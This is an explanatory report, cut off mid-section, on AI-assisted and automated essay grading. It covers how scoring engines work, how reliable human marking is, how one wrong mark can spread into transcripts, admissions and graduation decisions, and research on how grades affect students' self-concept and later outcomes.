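# Compounding errors and review standards in AI-assisted grading

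## How automated grading works and what counts as an error

Automated grading is the use of software to mark student work. The software may assign the mark itself, or it may suggest one that a teacher or examiner accepts or changes. Machines have marked multiple-choice answers for decades. Written answers are harder to mark because two careful people can give the same paragraph different marks. Even so, testing companies now use software to mark many essays, and some teachers ask general AI systems to grade classwork.

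Every way of marking produces some wrong marks. A wrong mark can fade when later and better evidence outweighs it, but it compounds when later decisions build on it. For example, a wrongly low essay score might put a student in an easier class, where the student learns less and scores low again. A school or exam body that uses grading software therefore needs a review standard, a rule for how much checking a mark must pass before anyone relies on it. To judge such a standard, one needs to know something about how the software produces a mark and what "wrong" can mean for an essay.

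### The main kinds of system

The simplest grading software applies a fixed rule. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, gives the example of a question whose answer is "oxygen". Examiners decide beforehand which misspellings to accept and whether to allow the chemical symbol. The software then gives one mark to every accepted answer and zero to the rest.

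No list of correct answers could cover every good essay, so essay marking needs an automated scoring engine. This is software that marks student answers, usually after training on answers that people have already marked. In a feature-based engine, the developers first choose what to measure in the text, such as vocabulary complexity or answer length, and there may be 1,500 of these measurements. They then fit a formula to a set of human-marked essays, weighting each measurement so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the human marks. To mark a new essay, the engine takes the same measurements and applies the same weights. An expert can follow the whole calculation. Including length may bring the engine's marks closer to the human ones, even though being longer does not make an essay better.

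A neural-network engine does not use the hand-picked list. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and training on marked answers changes those numbers until the outputs approach the human marks. The trained engine gives the same essay the same mark every time, but not even its builders can trace how a particular text led to its mark. Only further investigation can show whether the mark depends on the quality of the argument or on something correlated with it.

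A language model is a general AI system trained on large amounts of text. People can ask it to mark work, although it was not built for that task. Developers can train it further on marked answers (fine-tuning), or a user can ask it for a mark by giving it the essay, the rubric (the written criteria for each mark) and perhaps a few marked examples. The second method needs no stock of marked answers, which makes it attractive for exams that never reuse a question, but the same essay may get a different mark on a second run. Williamson warns that techniques for explaining the output of such models can produce misleading explanations.

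The table follows Williamson's classification.

| System | Same answer, same mark? | Can an expert trace the mark? | Possible sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Yes | Yes | The human marks used in training |
| Neural-network engine | Yes | No | The human marks used in training |
| Language model, fine-tuned on marked answers | Not always | No | The human marks and the model's original training text |
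| Language model given a rubric | Not always | No | The model's original training text |

Repeatability is easy to mistake for accuracy. An engine that marks one group's essays two points too low may do so with perfect consistency.

Dependence on marked answers also means that new prompts can require a return to human marking. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state went back to human markers for a year after at least five years of computer-assisted essay scoring. The state had introduced new writing prompts, and the scoring engine from its contractor, Cambium, had not been trained on them. The state planned to use that year's human marks to train the engine for later years.

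### One essay, from submission to recorded mark

Suppose a student in New Jersey types an essay for the state's graduation test. The scoring engine turns the text into numbers and produces marks for composition and conventions, the two dimensions of the state's rubric. A person reviews the essay if the system identifies it as "unusual" or "borderline", according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. The writing marks then count towards the student's overall English score. In England, where most exam answers are handwritten, software would have to recognise the handwriting before scoring the answer, and could misread it.

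The cut score is the score that separates two outcomes. On this test it is 450, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A student who scores 450 or above is "Graduation Ready", and a student who scores below 450 is "Not Yet Graduation Ready". This makes the test high-stakes, meaning that it contributes to a decision that can harm the student and is hard to reverse, although New Jersey offers retests, alternative tests and a portfolio appeal.

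People set the cut scores that separate performance levels. *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting* (Schiff and Boczany, 2026) describes how panels of teachers meet for two or three days with the test questions arranged from easiest to hardest. They match the questions to written descriptions of each performance level, discuss their judgements over several rounds and converge on recommended cut scores. The State Board of Education adopted the graduation cut scores on August 5, 2026, months after the students had sat the test.

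A person can enter this process at several places, and the job differs at each.

- As first marker, a person marks the essay and the engine marks it separately. A large gap between the two marks sends the essay to another person.
- As second marker, a person marks an essay that the engine has already marked. If the person cannot see the engine's mark, this is blind second marking.
- As checker, a person sees the engine's mark and accepts or changes it. Here there is a risk of anchoring, the pull that a number already on the page exerts on the judgement of someone asked to check it. Williamson adds that checking every answer this way saves no work.
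- As auditor, a person examines a sample of marks, or only the overall statistics, and leaves most individual marks alone. Williamson treats it as an open question whether watching the statistics counts as human review at all.

In hybrid scoring, software marks most answers and people mark a selected share. This creates a fairness problem because people and the software judge essays by slightly different criteria.

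### What makes a mark wrong

A short answer such as "oxygen" either deserves the mark or does not. For an essay, the nearest thing to a correct mark is the reference mark, which is the mark expert examiners would settle on after careful marking. English exam boards call it the "definitive" mark, and one or more senior examiners usually decide it. Williamson points out that it is not objectively correct, since several marks may be legitimate for the same essay. The reference mark can also be mistaken, and a sign of this is that most examiners independently give a different mark.

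A mark can differ from the reference mark because of random or systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from one mark to the next, as when a tired examiner is a point harsh on one essay and a point generous on another, and it tends to average out. Systematic error shifts marks in the same direction for the same kind of student or answer, so averaging more marks does not remove it. For example, an engine that gives low marks to an unfamiliar but effective style of writing will do the same to the next student who writes that way. When many people mark a cohort, their individual habits partly offset one another, whereas a single engine applies the same fault to every answer it marks.

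The public seems to tolerate random error more readily than bias, according to the assessment researcher Newton, whom Williamson cites. Newton says it is only slightly ironic to call unreliability "almost fair by definition", because random error favours nobody.

How much a marking error matters depends on where it falls on the scale. On a test with 60 marks and a pass line of 30, a student whose work deserves 42 but gets 41 still passes, while the same one-point error fails a student whose work deserves 30 but gets 29.

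If marking errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two marks, about two thirds of scores fall within two marks of the reference. A student whose reference mark is 30 then has roughly a 40% chance of failing. The chance is 23% at 31, about 1% at 34 and practically nil at 42. If the engine also marks one group of students one mark too low on average, a student in that group with a reference mark of 30 fails about 60% of the time. Running the same engine again would not remove this bias.

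New Jersey has a safeguard for part of this zone. An additional human scorer reviews a student's writing if the student finishes within two scale points of the cut score and received the lowest possible mark on both dimensions of the rubric. A student who scores 449 with a composition mark one step above the minimum gets no automatic second reading under this rule, even if the reference mark would have been one step higher than the mark given.

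### How often examiners match the reference mark

Software can only be judged against how well people grade the same work, and people disagree a good deal. *Marking consistency metrics*, a November 2018 Ofqual report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used records from England's summer 2017 exams. Exam boards routinely include answers with an agreed reference mark in examiners' work, without identifying them. These answers typically make up about 5% of what examiners mark. The researchers collected about 16.4 million comparisons, nearly all between an examiner's mark and a reference mark, and the rest from blind second marking. They measured how far marks differed from the reference on each question, combined the spread across all the questions in a qualification, and calculated how often the total would still fall in the "definitive" grade, the one the reference marks would give.

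The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 for every qualification. Grades are less reliable for single exam papers than for whole qualifications, because errors on different papers partly cancel. Ofqual's earlier figures for single papers, reported in Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*, were just over 50% for English literature, about 85% for physics and about 95% for French.

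Rhead and colleagues found that English examiners broadly resembled markers elsewhere in how consistently they marked individual answers. In international studies of questions worth six marks, exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%, and agreement within one mark from 87% to 98%.

*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, a commentary on the 2018 report from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, goes too far in calling those grades wrong. The exam boards' systems record only one mark as right for each answer, so a second defensible mark counts as a miss. Rhead and colleagues could not allow for this, but expected that doing so would have raised the probabilities. Other features of the method tend to make the reported probabilities too high. The researchers assumed that machine-marked questions had no errors, and some examiners may have remembered the planted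 answers. Small differences in marking also change more grades where few marks separate one grade from the next. An essay engine should therefore be compared with human markers on the same test and the same cut score, rather than with 0.52 as a general human standard.

Newer figures of this kind are hard to find. Sherwood complained in the education magazine *SecEd* that Ofqual had published grade reliability by subject just once, in 2018, although it could produce such figures routinely, according to its board papers. Ofqual does publish yearly data on challenges to grades, and Tes reported that the share of grades challenged fell from 5.1% in 2024 to 4.6% in 2025. But these data cover only grades that somebody chose to query, so they don't show how often examiners miss the reference mark across all students.

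Variation in human marking also limits how well anyone can show that a grading engine is accurate. Developers usually defend an engine by its agreement with human markers, and Williamson notes that the case for the automated marks can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human ones.

### How widely schools use it

Essay-scoring software is well established in the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to postgraduate study, and in the TOEFL test of English. Jeffrey Hauger, who directed New Jersey's state school assessments from 2010 to 2018, told Government Technology that from around 2016 one person and one program scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. The state later reduced the human role, and in 2025 software alone scored about 90% of the essays on its tests.

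New Jersey introduced new tests in 2026 under a two-year, $58.7 million contract with Cambium. The plan was to train the automated scoring engine on human scores from practice tests that students took the previous autumn. State officials stressed that the engine was not generative AI of the type behind ChatGPT. Cambium's proposal assumed that 25% of responses would go to trained human scorers. The actual share that spring may have differed. In July, Schiff and Boczany cited "extensive hand scoring" of the writing as one reason for late results, but gave no figure. In Texas, an automated engine does most of the initial grading of written answers, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026).

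Few individual teachers seem to use AI for grading. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covered 545 American teachers in April and May, and 62% had used AI for their work. Of those, 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all the teachers surveyed. The question combined grading with feedback, so the share who let AI propose an actual grade is presumably smaller.

Teachers who grade with AI often work without instructions. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers from February and March 2026, in which 58% had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Of the teachers who had received guidance on grading, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

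In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in a small Washington state pilot of a grading tool built on a language model, with 936 pieces of student work. In the median case, the tool graded 92% of the work submitted. The tool had less authority than that figure suggests, because students as well as teachers could start the grading, and teachers reviewed the results before returning their own grades. The teachers often liked the tool's written comments but distrusted its scores. One had set an assessment at 10 points and found that the tool had scored some students out of 20. Others saw it deduct points for things not in the rubric. A seven that the teacher would have made an eight is harder to notice than a total on the wrong scale, and could easily go into the gradebook unchanged.

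## Tracing a grade into records and decisions

Before a school lets software mark a piece of work, someone should list every use of the mark. The teacher may have only the first use in mind. A history teacher, for example, may treat an essay as practice, let a language model suggest the marks, and only glance at the results. But if the essay counts towards the course grade, it also counts towards the student's grade average, which people who never see the essay use to decide who gets a scholarship or a university place. The amount of checking should suit the most serious use, which may be years away.

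### From the gradebook to the transcript

Suppose a language model gives an American high school student's essay seven out of ten when the reference mark is eight, and the teacher accepts the seven. The essay is worth 10% of the course, so the student's course score is 89.4% instead of 90.4%. The school's cutoff for an A is 90%, so the student gets a B. An A counts for four points in the grade point average (GPA), and a B counts for three. Over 24 courses, the student therefore has 83 points instead of 84, and a GPA of 3.46 instead of 3.50. The student no longer qualifies for a scholarship that requires a 3.5.

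If grade bands are ten points wide and scores are spread evenly, an error that lowers the course score by one point changes the letter grade for about one student in ten. For the others, it changes only the score in the gradebook.

Each step also removes information that might have led someone to question the tenth student's mark. The gradebook holds a seven, but it may have no copy of the essay and no way to tell a mark the teacher chose from one the software suggested. The course grade then hides the 89.4%, since a student with 80.1% also gets a B. Nobody can tell from the GPA alone which course lowered it, let alone which essay. The transcript lists letters and an average with no margin of error, and an admissions officer may read it two years later, when the teacher has left and the essay is gone. A school can record which marks came from software, but it has to do so when the marks are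 entered.

England has a well-documented case of this kind of loss. Machin, McNally and Ruiz-Valenzuela (2020), in *Entry through the narrow door*, studied the GCSE, the exams that English students take at 16. In 2013 the English exam had a scale of 0 to 300, and a C, the lowest grade that counted as a good pass, started at 180. Students and their schools could find out the exact mark, but the further education colleges that many students moved to did not routinely receive it. To the college, a student who had missed a C by one mark looked the same as one who had missed it by thirty. The researchers suggest that this makes it hard for colleges to give suitable support to students who narrowly missed a C.

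### Who uses the record

Schools use grades first, to place students in classes and to decide who moves up a year or graduates. Later users include college admissions staff, scholarship offices, careers offices that allocate internships, and employers, according to Landaud, Maurin and colleagues in *The Value of a High School GPA*. The table is a starting list for a school considering automating some of its marking, and local rules will add rows.

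| Use | What the decision-maker usually sees | What has dropped out by then | What might outweigh one wrong mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course grade | Marks in the gradebook | The work itself, and whether software proposed the mark | The student's other marks in the course |
| Placement in an easier or harder class | A course grade or a test score | How close the student was to the line | Earlier grades, a teacher's recommendation |
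| Promotion to the next school year | Course grades, sometimes a test result | How close the student was to the line | A retest or a teacher's judgement |
| Graduation | Pass or fail on each requirement | The score and its margin of error | A retest, another route to the diploma, an appeal |
| Admission and scholarships | A grade average, often turned into a rank | Which marks moved the average | Admission tests, essays or interviews, where they count |
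| Internships and first jobs | A grade average or a single grade | Nearly everything about how the grade came about | An interview |
| School ratings | The share of students above a line | The individual students | Other measures in the rating |

The last column deserves the most attention, and the answers vary widely from place to place. Some universities read essays and references. In Norway, when a university programme has more applicants than places, admission depends almost entirely on GPA, with a few bonus points for things like military service. Israel is similar. *The Long-Run Economic Consequences of High-Stakes Examinations* (Ebenstein, Lavy and Roth, 2016) describes how each university there ranks applicants by a formula that combines their average on the national school-leaving exams with their score on a separate aptitude test. Essays and extracurricular activities carry no weight.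 The rank determines whether applicants get in and which subjects are open to them.

When places are awarded by rank, the effect of a marking error depends on which other applicants it affects. An engine that marks every applicant two points low leaves the order unchanged, so nobody loses a place. But if it marks only one school's students two points low, they fall in the ranking and other applicants get their places. An error in one student's favour can also take a place from another applicant, who will never know about it.

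School ratings are less sensitive to a single mark because random errors largely average out over hundreds of students, but systematic errors remain. In England, GCSE results feed into published performance tables, and families act on such figures. Machin and colleagues cite Battistin and Neri (2017), who used an anomaly in the marking of English primary school tests, in place until 2007, to show that chance differences in schools' published scores affected house prices.

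### How much a grade changes later on

None of the research described here on the later effects of grades involved grades given by AI. Economists identified students who got different grades for reasons that had little to do with their ability, then followed them for years. Their findings apply to software-marked work to the extent that a college or employer receives the same letter or number, and treats it the same way, whoever did the marking. The findings do not show how often software gets marks wrong.

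The English study is the most useful of these for a review standard because it looks at students just on either side of a grade boundary. Machin and colleagues studied 49,231 students who sat one exam board's higher-level English Language paper in June 2013 and ended up with a C or a D. They used a method called regression discontinuity. A student with 179 marks is hardly different from one with 180, so if their later outcomes differ, the grade is the likely cause.

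Re-marking complicated the comparison. Schools could pay about £40 to have an exam script marked again, and they did so more than 60% of the time for students very close to the C line. Some students who first received a D therefore finished with a C, depending partly on their school. The researchers had the marks from before any re-marking, so they could use the original mark to predict who would end up with a C. They also checked that students on the two sides of the line had similar backgrounds and similar test results at age 11.

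The table gives their estimates for students whose original mark was within ten marks of the line.

| Outcome | Rate among students first given a D | Change from getting a C instead |
|---|---|---|
| Out of education at 18 | 14.3% | 5.9 percentage points lower |
| Out of education, work and training at 18 | 5.3% | 2.8 points lower |
| Started an upper-secondary course by 19 | 79.1% | 8.8 points higher |
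| Completed upper-secondary level by 19 | 58.5% | 8.7 points higher |
| Started higher education by 19 | 16.0% | 4.0 points higher |

Estimates from the full range of C and D students are somewhat smaller. The effect on starting an upper-secondary course, for example, is 6.4 points. The higher-education result is less secure than the others because it loses statistical significance within the ten-mark range when the researchers compare only students from the same school.

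Most students who just missed a C still started an upper-secondary course, but the effect of 8.8 percentage points means that missing the grade kept roughly one in eleven from doing so. The immediate reason seems to be that missing a C closed off courses. Getting a C raised the chance of taking A-levels or similar academic courses at 17 by 10 to 15 points. It also raised the chance of having at least five GCSEs at C or above by about 10 points, so missing one C could leave a student below that threshold too.

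These students could catch up by retaking the exam, but only 29.3% of those without a C retook it within two years, and 45% of those who tried succeeded. England has since made retakes compulsory for students who miss the grade and stay in publicly funded education, so the effects may differ today.

The researchers found no comparable jump at the boundaries for B, A or A*. An extra mark made a large difference at 179 but very little at 209, the last mark before a B. A school with limited time for human review therefore needs to know which thresholds other people act on, and it can't learn this from the grade boundaries alone.

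#### Small changes in an average

Many uses of grades have no single line like this one. Landaud and colleagues could study the GPA itself because Norway leaves part of it to chance. Students take several of their final exams in randomly drawn subjects, which they learn less than a week beforehand. Each exam counts as much as a course grade. A student who is good at history and poor at chemistry gets a higher GPA if history is drawn than if chemistry is, without being a better student.

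The researchers measured this luck for 119,385 students in the academic track. For each subject, they estimated a student's expected exam grade from the results of schoolmates whose teachers had given them the same course grade. They then compared the subjects each student drew with all the combinations the student could have drawn.

A draw one standard deviation luckier than average raised GPA by only 2% of a standard deviation. It made no detectable difference to whether students went on to higher education or how long they stayed, but it slightly widened the range of programmes open to them. Among those who went to university and were working eight years after the exams, earnings were about 0.6% higher.

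The paper's best-known figure is that a rise of one standard deviation in GPA increases earnings by 33%. The researchers get it by scaling the small effect up about fifty times, to a change in GPA far larger than the exam draw normally produces, so it is the wrong number to quote for the harm from one bad mark. The 0.6% gives a better idea of the scale, but it is an average over many students, most of whom were probably nowhere near losing a place. Nearly all of the effect came from students who spent three years or less in higher education. Landaud and colleagues think employers pay more attention to the school grades of people who start work soon after school.

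Another Norwegian study, Andresen and Løkken's *High school dropout for marginal students*, suggests a smaller effect. It used the random choice of exam form and estimated effects on earnings close to zero for students on the margin, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

Ebenstein and colleagues used air pollution as their source of luck. They had records of 415,219 school-leaving exams that 55,796 Israeli students took between 2000 and 2002, and readings of fine particles in the air near each school on exam day. The government sets exam dates years ahead and students cannot reschedule, so a sandstorm on the day of the maths exam is bad luck. They compared each student's results on cleaner and dirtier days and found that a rise in pollution of one standard deviation lowered the score by 0.93 points out of 100. Pollution on the days before and after the exam made no meaningful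 difference.

They then checked on the same students in 2010, at ages 28 to 30. Ten more units on the air quality index, averaged over all of a student's exams, were associated with 1.64 fewer points in the exam average, 0.15 fewer years at university and 109 shekels (about $30) less in monthly pay, or some 2% of the average wage. This part of the study is less well controlled than the first because it compares different students at the same school. Their exposure to pollution differed because they chose different subjects or were born in different years. However, pollution had virtually no effect on enrolment in technical schools and other places that do not compete for students, which supports the researchers' interpretation, as one would expect this result if the damage came through admission scores.

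A student who takes an exam on a smoggy day writes a worse paper, and the low mark may be fair, whereas a marking error gives too low a mark to a paper that was fine. An admissions office that receives only the mark cannot tell which happened, so the consequences at that point should be much the same.

### When the error favours the student

A generous grading error can affect a student's later schooling and income. The best-known evidence comes from Sweden, where Diamond and Persson (2016) studied teachers who marked national maths tests for 15- and 16-year-olds and raised some scores over a grade boundary. Diamond and Persson had no record of the original scores, so they estimated what the distribution would have looked like if teachers had not raised any. According to Machin and colleagues' summary, the students who benefited were more likely to get the maths grade they needed to enter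 any upper-secondary school, did better once they were there, and had higher incomes at 23. The raised scores did not reflect any extra knowledge of maths. Diamond and Persson suggest that the higher grade gave the students confidence, or that it led later teachers to mark them more kindly.

If later teachers do mark more kindly because of an earlier grade, then later grades are not an independent check on it, and a school has less reason to expect them to correct an early error.

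Results in New York were more mixed. Dee and colleagues (2019), whose work Machin and colleagues also describe, found that teachers there had raised failing scores on the state's high school exams to passing. Students whose scores were raised were more likely to graduate but less likely to meet the requirements for the more advanced diploma. This is probably because weaker students avoided repeating a class, while stronger ones missed preparation they needed for harder courses. So a mark that is too high can also harm a student, especially when it means the student no longer gets help. Few students will complain about such a mark, so a review process that relies on complaints will mostly miss it.

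The consequences of a grade also depend on what a country attaches to it. Machin and colleagues also cite Clark and Martorell (2014), who found that American students who barely missed earning a high school diploma later earned about as much as those who barely got one. A cut score that seems important can have little effect on pay, and one that seems minor can have large consequences, so it helps to find out how people use a result.

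### Placement in the wrong class

Many American colleges give new students a short test in maths and English. Those who score below a cutoff must take remedial classes, which cover pre-college material. About half of all new students take at least one, according to a commentary by Scott-Clayton, an economist at Columbia University, and community colleges often use the test score alone to decide who has to take them.

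*Improving the Targeting of Treatment*, a 2012 working paper by Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield, estimated that colleges relying on the tests severely misplaced roughly one in four test-takers in maths and one in three in English. They sent far too many students to remedial classes, and made the opposite mistake less often. The research organisation MDRC notes in a later report on placement that some of the misplaced students could have succeeded in a college-level course straight away.

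A college can score a placement test perfectly and still misplace the student, because one short test is a weak guide to how somebody will do in a course. More accurate automated grading will not fix a decision that relies too heavily on one score, and when a decision relies on one score, there is no other evidence to offset an error in that score.

Scott-Clayton and colleagues propose using the high school transcript, either together with the test or in place of it. They calculate that this would considerably reduce placement errors and let colleges put substantially fewer students in remedial classes without lowering success rates in college-level courses. The transcript presumably helps because it contains the judgements of many teachers over several years. If the same grading engine had marked much of the student's work, the transcript would contain fewer separate judgements than it appears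 to, and colleges would have less reason to trust it as a second opinion.

### Minnesota's wrong scores in 2000

In the spring of 2000, students in Minnesota took a basic-skills maths test that they had to pass, along with reading and writing tests, to graduate. The state's contractor, National Computer Systems (NCS), made a scoring error that gave more than 47,000 students an incorrect score, according to *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* (Bowman, 2000). Of these students, 7,930 were told they had failed when they had passed, including 54 in their final year who wrongly went without a diploma.

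The state had not noticed the mistake. In July, Martin Swaden asked to see the exam his 15-year-old daughter had failed, and his request led to the investigation that uncovered it. NCS later said the state's education department shared the blame because it had been slow to respond to Swaden and had no quality checks of its own.

By then people had acted on the scores. The 54 missing diplomas were the most visible harm, and a list of uses drawn up in advance would surely have included graduation. It might not have included the rest of what followed:

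- Students had gone to summer school although they did not need it, and the state and NCS argued over who should pay.
- Families had paid for maths tutoring. Some parents and students had missed work, according to a lawyer for one of the families.
- Schools had planned the next year's classes around the results, and younger students had to change their course selections.
- Students in their last two years of school had to sort out their plans for after graduation.

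In Minneapolis, the largest district, 40 counsellors met one by one with the 538 affected students. By early September, staff had spent more than 400 hours on meetings and paperwork, or about 45 minutes for each student, even though the district knew exactly which students the error had affected. Families filed at least four class-action lawsuits against NCS. The company offered the affected seniors $1,000 each towards tuition and offered to repay families for tutoring, although the lawyer for the first family to sue said the tutoring offer came only after the lawsuit. The state withheld about $300,000 from the company's $3 million contract and then renewed the contract for a year, partly because, the education commissioner said, "there isn't really a blemish-free testing company out there."

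The Minnesota error occurred in scoring a maths test and did not involve AI. One mistake in a central scoring process affected tens of thousands of students at once, and schools made decisions based on the results before anyone looked at an exam paper. A faulty essay engine could do the same, but the error may be harder to discover. A parent can check the answers on a maths paper, but a parent who asks to see an essay marked one point too low will see a mark that looks debatable and will probably not challenge it.

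Other evidence about the same students can expose an error sooner. In Mississippi in 2024, a testing company used faulty settings that misplaced the thresholds between achievement levels. Our Tupelo (2024) reported that state officials thought the results looked odd but could not find anything wrong. The state released the results to school districts on June 17. Many districts saw the problem at once because they could look at individual students. The largest district had also tested its students throughout the year and knew roughly what to expect. The state confirmed the error by July 2.

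After rescoring, 12 more Mississippi students became eligible to graduate, though their corrected scores were still below passing. Mississippi lets students who come close enough to passing the test graduate if their class grades are good, so a score change well below the pass line was enough for these students. A list of uses that recorded only "pass" and "fail" would have left them out. It would also have left out the fact that classroom marks can decide who graduates, which a teacher testing a grading tool on weekly essays may not realise.

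In Minneapolis, the lead counsellor, Philip Cognetta, had to tell 16 seniors they had earned diplomas after all. Cognetta worried more about students who were already struggling when they got the false result. Some heard they had failed, and then "their grades just took a nose dive."

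## How a grade changes what students and teachers believe

The Minneapolis students whose grades fell after a false "fail" knew as much maths right after the result as they had before it. If the result caused the fall, as their counsellor believed, it did so by changing what they thought of themselves or how the adults around them treated them. Psychologists and economists have studied both possibilities for decades, nearly always with marks from people or conventional tests. Research on marks that students know came from AI is much newer and mostly examines whether students trust those marks.

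### Academic self-concept and the reciprocal effects model

Academic self-concept is a student's view of their own ability in a subject or in school generally. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. *I Feel Competent, Therefore I Am* (Núñez-Regueiro, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) used six statements, which French students rated from 1 (not at all true for them) to 7 (very true). One statement was about doing very well in the subject. Another was about often forgetting what they had learned, and agreeing with it lowered the self-concept score. Students answered separately for maths and French, because a student can feel capable in only one of them. Their self-concept correlated only weakly with their test results, at 0.27 to 0.37 in maths and 0.10 to 0.20 in French.

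Two theories long competed to explain why ability and self-concept go together. In one, students who do well come to feel capable. In the other, students who feel capable try harder and persist longer, so they learn more. The reciprocal effects model, which the psychologist Herbert Marsh helped develop, holds that both happen. If it is right, a wrong grade could eventually become accurate. For example, a student who deserved an eight might get a seven, think less of their own writing, put less work into the next essay and hand in one that deserves a seven.

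In *Causal Ordering of Academic Self-Concept and Academic Achievement*, Marsh (1990) used data on 1,456 American students from Grade 10 until a year after high school. Self-concept in one year predicted grades in the next, but earlier grades had no effect on later self-concept. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) pooled 68 studies that followed students over time and found effects in both directions. Among students who started with the same self-concept, those whose achievement was one standard deviation higher had, on average, a self-concept 0.16 standard deviations higher at the next measurement. The effect of self-concept on later achievement was half as large, at 0.08.

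Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the effect of one cycle. A fall of one standard deviation in achievement would lower self-concept by 0.16 and, in turn, later achievement by about 0.013. A one-point error on a single essay is usually a much smaller shock than a fall of one standard deviation.

The two effects may also work at different speeds. Núñez-Regueiro and colleagues followed 9,357 students at French vocational high schools and tested them three times over two school years. When students did better in maths than they usually did, their self-concept was higher within the same few weeks or months (coefficients of 0.16 to 0.22). Higher self-concept predicted better maths results about eight months later (0.11 to 0.16). Both effects were smaller in French. The paper also describes the effects as gains of a quarter to a half of a standard deviation, but those figures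 come from a conversion that more than doubles the coefficients.

If this timing is right, a school that corrects a wrong mark within a few weeks might restore the student's confidence before their learning suffers. The study did not test whether confidence recovers after a correction.

The effect of self-concept on learning is the more doubtful of the two. Some students are both more able and more confident throughout their schooling, perhaps because of their family background, and in older statistical models this lasting difference can look like cause and effect. In several studies that separated lasting differences from short-term ups and downs, the effect of self-concept on skills disappeared. Núñez-Regueiro and colleagues also separated the two and still found the effect, although the effect in French disappeared in one of their checks. About half of their test results and questionnaires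 were missing by the last round, and their data are correlational.

An experiment can test cause and effect more directly. *Academic motivation–achievement cycle and the behavioural pathways* (2025) reports one in which 309 Dutch undergraduates spent an hour learning English vocabulary. Halfway through, the researchers gave them false feedback that their results had declined. Achievement affected motivation but not the reverse, and the false feedback only partly supported the effect on motivation. The experiment measured motivation, which is broader than self-concept, and an hour is too short to rule out an effect that takes months.

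It is also unclear how far these figures apply to marking errors. The French study measured achievement with tests that outside teachers marked without knowing whose they were, so the results were close to what students could really do. A student who is getting better at maths notices in class that the answers come more easily, and might gain confidence without ever seeing a mark. A wrong mark has no such experience to support it, so it probably affects self-concept less, at least when other marks contradict it.

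### Performance labels in Massachusetts

*How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2011) studies a situation much closer to a marking error, in which students with almost the same skills received different messages about those skills. Massachusetts gave every student who took its maths test a score from 200 to 280 and one of four labels, each covering about 20 points: Warning (called Failing in Grade 10), Needs Improvement, Proficient or Advanced. The researchers compared students just above and just below each cutoff, the same method Machin and colleagues used for the English GCSE.

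The researchers chose labels that carried no official consequences for students. The state treated students on both sides of the line alike, and colleges did not receive the information. The researchers left out the failing line on the Grade 10 test, which students had to pass to graduate, and students whose chance of a state scholarship could depend on an Advanced label. Any remaining difference in college enrolment therefore probably came from how students, parents or teachers reacted to the label.

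The study covered low-income students in 22 urban school districts who took the test between 2003 and 2007. The table gives the estimated change in the share who enrolled in college within a year of their expected graduation.

| Label received | Grade 8 test | Grade 10 test |
|---|---|---|
| Needs Improvement instead of Warning | 2.1 percentage points higher | Left out |
| Proficient instead of Needs Improvement | No effect found | No effect found |
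| Advanced instead of Proficient | No effect found | 5.1 points higher |

Fewer than 60% of the students near the Advanced line in Grade 10 went to college, so 5.1 points is a large change for a one-word label to cause. The effect was concentrated among students who had said just before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. In that group, the Advanced label raised enrolment by 9.9 points, from about 39% to 49%. Students who already planned to attend one showed no clear response. Papay and colleagues had expected this, on the theory that people with firm beliefs about themselves pay less attention to new information.

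The evidence is weaker than the size of these effects suggests. The 2.1-point estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 5.1-point estimate passes it, with a p-value of 0.024, but it is one of five comparisons. If the labels had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. The result for students without college plans is stronger, with a p-value of 0.010. The published version, *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2016), also reports persistent effects on college-going. The researchers chose urban, low-income students because their earlier work had found that failing a graduation exam affected this group but not wealthier or suburban students, so labels may have a smaller effect on other students.

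Comparing students on either side of a cutoff cannot show whether the better label encouraged some or the worse one discouraged others. Papay and colleagues looked for clues in students' earlier results, assuming that a label changes a student's mind only if it differs from the last one. Near the bottom of the Grade 8 scale, the label mattered only to students who had previously done better than Warning, which suggests that an unexpected Warning discouraged them. Near the top, encouragement seemed to matter more. A grading engine that wrongly gives a student a much lower result than before could therefore do harm even if nobody else acts on it.

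The students' reports already gave the exact score and its margin of error, with a diagram, which was enough information to see how little the label meant. Printing a margin of error next to an automated score may therefore do little for a student who reads only the word "Warning". A school that lists the uses of a mark should include the wording the student will read, and any cutoff score where that wording changes may need extra checking.

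Students who missed a C in English GCSE lost access to some courses, but some may also have left education because the grade discouraged them. Papay and colleagues warn that studies of cutoffs can mix up these two effects. In the English case, lost access to courses is still the better explanation for most of the damage, because missing a B or an A could also discourage students, and Machin and colleagues found no comparable jump at those boundaries.

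### Where a student stands in the class

Students also judge themselves against their classmates. In *Top of the Class*, Murphy and Weinhardt (2019) studied almost 2.3 million English pupils from 14,500 primary schools who took national tests in English, maths and science at 11, 14 and 16. They used the results at 11 to rank each pupil in each subject within their year group at school, typically about 27 children.

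Two pupils can be equally far above their class average and still rank differently. A pupil ten points above the average may be third in one class but only tenth in another, where a few very low scores pull the average down. Murphy and Weinhardt compared pupils like these, whose ranks differed because of who happened to be in their class.

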